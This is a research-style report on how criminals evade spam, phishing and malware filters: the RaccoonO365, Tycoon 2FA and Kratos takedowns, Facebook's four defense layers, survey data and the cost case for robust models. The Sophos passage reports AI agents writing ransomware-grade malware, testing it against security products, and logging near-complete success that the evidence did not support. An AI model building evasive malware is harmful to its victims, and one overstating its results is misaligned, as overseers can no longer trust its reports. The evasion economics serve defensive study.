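In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a phishing service that imitated Microsoft's login pages. Microsoft (2025) traced at least $100,000 in payments and estimated that they came from 100 to 200 subscriptions, or $500 to $1,000 each. Customers had stolen at least 5,000 passwords since July 2024, which works out to 25 to 50 per subscription and about $20 per password. These estimates are rough because Microsoft thinks it probably undercounted the subscriptions and knows only the minimum number of thefts.

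Tycoon 2FA, a far larger service, had thousands of customers and an estimated 96,000 victims from 2023 on, according to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026). On March 4, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners announced the seizure of 330 of its domains. CrowdStrike saw daily activity fall to 25% of its earlier level on March 4 and 5, then return to normal. Some of the service's domains and servers had survived, and CrowdStrike knew of no arrests.

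Microsoft (2026) says that Tycoon 2FA probably became popular because of action against two rivals, Caffeine and RaccoonO365, but the dates support only part of this explanation. Tycoon 2FA already accounted for about 62% of the phishing that Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, several months before the RaccoonO365 seizure. The seizure may have brought Tycoon 2FA more customers, but it can't explain how the service became dominant.

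Several more takedowns followed in 2026:

- *SniperDz.* Interpol led an operation against this phishing service, which had been running for about ten years, according to Poireault (2026), in *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*.
- *Outsider.* The FBI seized servers and money from a service that had used more than a million phishing addresses, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*, reported in June. By September it had produced 700 new pages, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*.
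- *Kratos.* German and US authorities disabled more than 200 servers, and police arrested the administrator. More than 1,800 criminals had rented the service and ran 15,000 campaigns a month, or about eight each, according to Claessens (2026), in *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos*.
- *EvilTokens.* Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites in September, and British police arrested two men, who are now on bail. Greig reports that the service had been linked to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes since February.

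Arrests may explain why Scan4You disappeared and Tycoon 2FA did not. CrowdStrike also thinks takedowns work better when police combine them with arrests. But these are only two cases, and the services differed in other ways. A phishing service can replace its domains cheaply, while a scanner depends on customers trusting its operator with their unreleased malware.

Thomas and colleagues argue that defenders should look for suppliers that many criminals share and cannot easily replace, as banks were for pharmacy spammers. Their examples show why it matters that a supplier is hard to replace. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but did nothing to prevent new registrations, and the merchants were selling accounts again within two weeks. Google blocked free internet phone numbers that merchants often used to verify accounts, which raised the price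 of accounts by 30–40% but did not end the trade.

Microsoft's action against Fox Tempest had a similar aim. It revoked more than 1,000 certificates, according to Microsoft (2026), and in May 2026 it seized the group's website. Customers complained that they could not get their malware signed, and the operators tried to move them to another signing service. The action will therefore have a lasting effect only if other signing companies also check their customers more carefully.

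Another weakness of a shared tool is that each customer's attacks give defenders more samples to learn from. Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62% of the phishing that Microsoft blocked, which reflects both its popularity and how often Microsoft caught it.

Each customer's attacks give defenders more samples of a tool, which can limit what its seller earns. Suppose defenders can recognize a tool reliably after collecting 5,000 samples, and each customer's attacks supply 10 a month. The tool lasts five months with 100 customers and one month with 500. If each customer pays $300 a month, the seller takes in $150,000 either way. More customers bring in the money sooner, but the total rises only if the seller raises the price or changes the tool often enough to make old samples useless. Real defenders don't learn at such a steady rate, but the example helps explain why some sellers charge thousands of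 dollars. Tycoon 2FA's operator also turned away Microsoft's investigators because they had no trusted intermediary to vouch for them, a requirement that must have kept out some genuine customers too.

### Whether anyone sells computed perturbations

The services described in these court cases, price surveys and reports on criminal forums sell disguises, test results, false reputations and ready-made phishing pages, and none of them sells computed adversarial perturbations.

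One likely reason is that a perturbation computed against one model may not work on another, and customers want to get past whatever products their victims use. Kaspersky could not find one addition that disguised most files from even a single neural network. A crypting service that alters each file separately could still compute the changes, but trial and error with a private scanner may be cheaper.

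Advertisements don't mention such perturbations, but some sellers may still use them. A crypting service could train a substitute model without telling its customers, who care only whether the file gets through. Private scanners fit one part of the bolder forecast, because they sell systematic queries. But Scan4You was already operating in 2009, and its customers wanted to evade all antivirus detection, whether or not it used machine learning.

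The whole market may also be smaller than its reputation suggests. Van Wegberg and colleagues studied eight anonymous online markets from 2011 to 2017 and estimated that criminals sold at least $8 million of tools and services to other criminals. Services for turning stolen assets into money brought in the most. Many other products sold only modestly, and Van Wegberg and colleagues called the trend toward ready-made cybercrime "spottier" than people had assumed. Their figures are minimums, and they leave out much of the current trade in phishing kits because anonymous markets are badly suited to subscriptions.

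AI could reduce attackers' need to buy evasion tools and services. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whose dozen or so AI agents wrote malware and tested it on separate virtual machines against security products, including those of Sophos and CrowdStrike. The agents tried more than 70 techniques from published research in days instead of weeks. The agents reported almost complete success in their notes, which Sophos says the evidence did not fully support, but the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware. Because the attacker had built a private scanner, there was no outside operator who could expose it and no shared service for defenders to watch. Sophos still found it because the attacker was running it inside a customer's network.

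## What stops evasion from working at scale, and what attackers do instead

Content that fools a classifier in a test may earn an attacker very little on a large platform, because the platform also runs other checks and seldom explains why it refused something.

### Facebook's four layers

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook with a link to a paid site. Many research papers would model this as a contest between the picture and a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe a funnel of four layers instead. The spammer has to get through all of them:

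- *Automation.* The first layer looks for programs acting in place of people. It covers reading pages as well as posting, and it stops anyone who sends many trial posts in a short time.
- *Access.* Posting requires an account, so the second layer looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and other permissions that the user obtained dishonestly.
- *Activity.* The third layer examines how the account behaves, including whom it contacts and how fast it acts.
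- *Application.* Only the fourth layer judges the content itself, for example with classifiers for nudity or hate speech.

Facebook relies on the first three layers to stop most professional abuse, so the content classifiers mainly deal with small violations by real users. Yet those classifiers are what researchers usually attack.

The layers also share signs of possible abuse. If an account looks slightly fake, but not enough to block, Facebook may lower the limit on how fast it can post. A separate system then selects a response, such as banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

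### The arithmetic of layers

Apruzzese and colleagues give no pass rates for the layers, so the numbers here are invented. If the layers work independently, the overall pass rate is the product of the four separate rates:

q = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

If each of the four layers lets through 30% of the spam posts that reach it, 0.81% get through all four. If the spammer then disguises the picture well enough to raise the application layer's pass rate from 30% to 90%, the overall rate rises to 2.43%. Even a perfect disguise would raise it only to 2.7%.

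Tripling the pass rate adds only 16,200 successful posts per million attempts. If each earns a tenth of a cent, the disguise brings in about $16 more per million attempts. A method that cost $5,000 to develop would pay for itself after about 300 million attempts.

In practice the layers are rarely independent, because an attacker who is good at passing one is often good at passing the others. Suppose a tenth of the posts come from skilled attackers, who pass each layer 90% of the time, and the rest come from attackers who pass each layer 23.3% of the time. Each layer, tested separately, would still pass 30% of all the posts. But 6.8% of the posts would get through all four layers, eight times as many as if the layers were independent, and 96% of those would come from skilled attackers. If all four layers relied on the same evidence, they would block the same posts, and 30% would get through.

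In the 2020 malware contest, the winning detector combined several classifiers and stopped 77% of the malware that contestants sent. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning attacker still got every file past every detector by embedding the malware in other programs. The classifiers probably failed together because they all examined the same altered file.

Stealing a trusted account changes the result even more, because an account with years of ordinary use may pass the access and activity layers automatically. If the thief also posts by hand, the automation layer has nothing to detect.

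| Attacker | Plain picture | Disguised picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fake account, automated posting | 0.81% | 2.43% |
| Trusted account, automated posting | 9% | 27% |
| Trusted account, posting by hand | 30% | 90% |

A spammer with a fake account can raise the pass rate far more by obtaining a trusted account than by disguising the picture, which helps explain why criminals buy so many accounts. Disguising the picture helps most once an attacker has gotten past the other layers of defense.

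Posting by hand, however, is too slow to earn a spammer much. Someone who makes one post a minute for eight hours makes 480 posts. If 90% get past the filter and each of those brings in a tenth of a cent, they earn 43 cents. The last row of the table therefore fits a spammer less well than a fraudster who expects thousands of dollars from one victim, or a propagandist or stalker who isn't after money.

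### How little a refusal reveals

Bursztein advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it as long as possible. In particular, operators should avoid returning detailed error codes or a classifier's confidence.

The email security company Proofpoint had a spam filter that added metadata to the emails it processed. Outsiders used the metadata to build a copy of the filter's model, worked out evasions on the copy, and then used them against the real filter. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris rate the danger as low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's system untouched.

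Several layers of filtering make it harder for an attacker to learn whether a disguise works, even when the attacker can see which posts appeared. Suppose the spammer tests the new disguise by posting plain and disguised pictures and comparing how many get through. If the content classifier were the only check, 30% of plain pictures and 90% of disguised ones would get through, and about ten of each would usually be enough to see the difference. With all four layers, those rates fall to 0.81% and 2.43%, and the spammer needs about 950 pictures of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

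The spammer would have to make 1,900 posts to test one idea, and the automation layer is designed to detect this behavior. If every blocked post also cost the spammer a 50-cent account, the test would cost about $930. A researcher who queries a classifier directly avoids both the automation checks and the cost of lost accounts.

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, made a similar point to other researchers in his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He asked whether there were any real attacks yet and listed the limits attackers face against real systems. With a content filter, the attacker can make only limited queries and doesn't know the model's design or how the system processes images before classifying them. With a malware detector, the attacker can make almost no queries.

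Operators can also make attacks harder to start. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring something like a credit card before anyone can use a model, so that an attacker has to get past that requirement first, even if the model itself is weak.

### Volume and repetition

Spammers can't easily avoid these problems by acting like ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that one post earns so little that a spammer has to make a great many, usually with automation, which ordinary users don't do. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated real users carefully would be hard to detect but would earn almost nothing, so Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable for Facebook's activity layer to miss such spammers.

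A language model can reword a scam for every recipient, but each version still has to lead to a website, phone number or payment address that the scammer controls. Scammers reuse these destinations, so once defenders recognize one, they can block every message that leads to it. The scammer can keep switching to new destinations, but has to pay for each new domain or account.

Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a July 2022 Twitter exchange about, among other things, how quickly defenders can use such repetition. In it, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces varied malware with no obvious common mark takes more resources than computing a perturbation. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them "within a few hours" and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool.

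Battista Biggio, one of the first researchers to study these attacks, replied that automated searches could still find blind spots in complex systems. Biggio added that the experiments were meant to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, not to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point but were discussing different attackers. Companies worry most about large-scale attacks, while many researchers assume a subtle attacker.

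Nobody tested Berlin's prediction, and its figure of a few hours may be optimistic. The Cylance bypass added the same text to every file, yet Skylight reported two months later that the home edition was still vulnerable.

### Attacks on unfamiliar models

A disguise developed on a substitute model may not work on the real filter. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. In the example above, suppose the disguise works on a third of the pictures that the content classifier would have blocked. That layer's pass rate rises from 30% to 53%, but the overall pass rate rises only from 0.81% to 1.4%.

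Other experiments had very different results. Live loan screening accepted 13.6% of the altered applications that Cartella and colleagues submitted, while Kaspersky's attacks worked about as well with substitute models as with full knowledge of the real one. Transfer attacks seem to work much better when the attacker can study how a filter calculates its features and scan any number of files, as in Kaspersky's experiment.

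Evasion attacks can also work on a system in commercial use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack that needed to change only a few bytes per file. The paper also warns that developers now build machine-learning models into tools that don't appear to contain any. Adding a learned component to a filter may therefore give attackers a new weakness, especially if fooling that component lets them avoid later checks. Researchers carried out this attack, so it doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

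Retraining a filter can stop a disguise from working, because the attacker developed it against an older model. Raff and colleagues give quarterly retraining as an example but call it slow, and a spammer could make a lot of money in three months.

### What limits the defenders

Additional layers reduce the share of abuse that gets through, but they also produce more false positives. If each of four independent layers wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate posts, together they block about 0.4%. On a platform with 10 million legitimate posts a day, that is 40,000 mistakes instead of the 10,000 made with one layer. An operator who can accept only 0.1% in total has to limit each layer to about 0.025%, which requires more lenient thresholds that let more abuse through. Sharing suspicion between layers, as Facebook does, lets an operator use weak evidence without blocking people at every step.

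Human review is expensive because reviewers spend so much of their time on harmless or ordinary cases. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent analysts 9,174 uncertain pages in one month. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 300 hours, or roughly two analysts working full time. The two researchers who searched the queue found one apparently evasive page for every 46 they checked. At the same speed, finding each evasive page would take about an hour and a half.

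Retraining also takes time, partly because a hasty update can do damage. Bursztein recommends running a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and testing it on a carefully chosen set of known attacks and normal content. This can reveal poisoned training data, but the old classifier stays in use until the tests are finished.

Defenders can sometimes detect a new attack before they have any examples of it. When the price of bitcoin rose above $10,000 in late 2017, criminals rushed to mine it on Google's cloud computers. They abused free trials, paid with stolen cards and hijacked customers' accounts. Google had not anticipated this, but its system for spotting unusual behavior detected the mining because computers use their resources very differently when they start to mine. That change is hard to disguise, whereas a scam message that resembles ordinary mail would not stand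 out in the same way.

Privacy rules limit what defenders can collect and share, so a gang that one company has learned to recognize can move to another that has never seen its messages. Apruzzese and colleagues call users' privacy the most common reason researchers can't publish real attack data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to report security incidents involving AI agents, notes that even a report about an attack has to comply with the European Union's data protection law.

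Small services often have only one filter. A small forum, for example, may rent a content classifier and have no team to study automation or fake accounts. If a disguise raises the share of an attacker's posts that pass the classifier from 30% to 90%, the share that get onto the forum rises by the same amount. Experiments on a single classifier are therefore more relevant to such a forum than to Facebook. The forum has fewer users to defraud, but if many forums rent the same filter, one disguise may work on all of them.

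### What attackers do instead

Attackers often avoid the classifier altogether. Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stealing passwords and compromising a supplier's software. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) similarly reports that, in Microsoft's own security tests, ordinary access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

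Attackers can also exploit the software around a model. Some years before 2018, according to Bursztein, a spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated parts of a message. The spammer filled a hidden part with the names of reputable websites, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favor. Like most padding, this required knowledge of how email works but no calculation.

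In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's facial recognition check. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues argue that the office made itself needlessly vulnerable by using facial recognition, and that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better defense than a more robust model.

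Some attackers use an operator's complaint system against other people instead of trying to get something past a filter. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to damage the CNN app's ranking in app stores. Bursztein also found a post on a criminal forum about using Google to take out a competitor. An operator can make such attacks harder by giving users' reports less weight, but it then learns more slowly about abuse its filters have missed.

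### Incidents and surveys

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The available records show nothing close to that.

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search misses attacks that reporters described in other words, and the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

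Researchers also mostly studied systems other than spam and fraud filters. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used image data and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs or economics. The successful attacks in these papers are therefore weak evidence of what would work against a spam filter or a bank's fraud filter.

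Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 machine learning practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four said they had seen someone get around an AI system.

| What the 24 practitioners described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as botnets | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on machine learning were doubtful or simple. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving cars, which the practitioners did not think anyone had caused on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent spam to improve their chances. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

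The most relevant example isn't among the five because it came in response to another question. One practitioner had seen users post different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results to help others evade them. These users were systematically querying a live filter, as in the bolder forecast, but by hand.

Newer surveys report more attacks on AI, mostly of a different kind. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 302 security leaders, conducted between March and May 2025, 32% said their organizations had been attacked through the prompt of an AI application in the previous year, and 62% reported a deepfake attack. According to CIO Dive, IBM's 2025 study of 600 organizations found that 13% of reported breaches involved AI models or applications, mostly through compromised apps, programming interfaces or plug-ins. IBM (2026) found that roughly one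 in five organizations had such a breach, and that 92% of those organizations lacked proper access controls for their AI.

These surveys are good evidence that people now attack AI systems, especially chatbots and assistants, but they don't measure how often attackers evade content filters. An attacker who gets in through a plug-in because access controls are missing doesn't have to fool a classifier.

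Surveys that ask specifically about attacks on machine-learning models remain small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, but a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference, and concern is a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

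Collections of AI incidents have grown, but few focus on attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison of these collections, updated in July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had more than 16,600 entries, but these cover every kind of harm involving AI. The US research organization MITRE had only 31 case studies in its collection of attacks on AI systems. Most collections rely on media reports, so they would miss an evasion that no journalist heard about.

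Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most from MITRE's collection. Several were academic experiments, others were weaknesses that outsiders had found and reported to the company, and only one, the Chinese tax fraud, was a theft by criminals.

### Why so few computed attacks are on record

One explanation is that attackers don't need computed perturbations while simpler methods work. Berlin made this argument in the 2022 exchange, asking why Sophos should prioritize such attacks when so many more common ones already got past detection. The crude changes on the 100 evasive phishing pages fit this explanation.

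Attackers may also have little opportunity. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the attacks in research papers with how companies use AI. Earlier surveys had found that practitioners were not very worried about such attacks, and the paper suggests that they may be right, because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

The other explanation is that computed attacks happen but defenders don't recognize them. A blurred logo looks the same whether a phisher blurred it by hand or a program calculated the blur. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't prove it yet.

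The sample was also too small to rule out rare attacks. If 1% of evasive phishing pages contained computed changes, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time. Finding none among 100 pages would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, even if analysts could recognize every computed change.

Practitioners may also miss attacks simply because they don't know about them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realize. It cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the main types of attack. Others may notice the damage but not know whether it was deliberate. One practitioner in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described a family of malware so common in the training data that it made a new model worse than the old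 one. A poisoning attack would have the same effect, but the practitioner blamed a badly configured filter.

For mass spam and malware, the first explanation has better support, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on recognizing altered samples. None of the documented evasion services sells computed perturbations. If thousands of attackers were using such perturbations, some would probably have bought the tools from others. A skilled group could still be building its own tools and attacking a few targets.

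Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts and wrote in September 2026 that criminals had not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimized against a model. This is the most recent expert statement, but the studies they cite for it are from 2023 and 2024, before attackers could give such work to capable AI agents.

### Whether filters need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't yet need a robust model, one that computed perturbations can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

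They compare the costs with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of its decisions that involve an attack, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth using when

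z < k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, k is 1 and the condition becomes z < p × A. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of decisions involve an attack, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The table covers other cases.

| Share of decisions involving an attack | Largest acceptable loss if an attack costs the same as a mistake | If it costs ten times as much |
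|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5 points | 50 points |

A company that uses machine learning to forecast its own sales probably belongs in the first row, or faces no attacks at all. A spam filter or malware detector constantly processes hostile inputs, so the general advice applies less well to it. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They also consider robust training one of the few workable remedies for the Cylance bypass.

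The calculation still favors robust models too much in some respects. It leaves out the cost of training, and it assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, although other layers would stop many of them. It also treats all lost accuracy alike. A robust malware detector that loses one percentage point of accuracy by wrongly flagging harmless files may flag about 1% of them, ten times the limit for many uses.

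An operator can estimate p by carefully checking a random sample of decisions. If 3,000 randomly chosen deliveries include no missed spam, the share of spam among all deliveries is probably below 0.1%. This works even if computed changes are impossible to recognize, because the operator can count a message as a miss without knowing how the spammer disguised it.

The case against robust models may weaken as attacks become easier to develop. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can defeat published defenses on their own, a job that normally takes an expert. It includes 51 defense implementations from research papers and 24 from a course for people learning to test defenses. An agent that does well on these tasks could also adapt a published attack to a new filter if it had enough access to the filter or a good substitute.

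Raff and colleagues accept that attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

However, automation also makes simpler methods cheaper. Suppose a computed attack costs $2,000 to prepare and a simple one costs $200. If AI agents reduce these costs to $100 and $20, the computed attack becomes 20 times cheaper, but a criminal who gets the same result from either will still choose the simple one. The computed attack becomes the better choice only when defenders make the simple one fail so often that the computed one succeeds more than five times as often. Before the costs fell, it had to succeed more than ten times as often.
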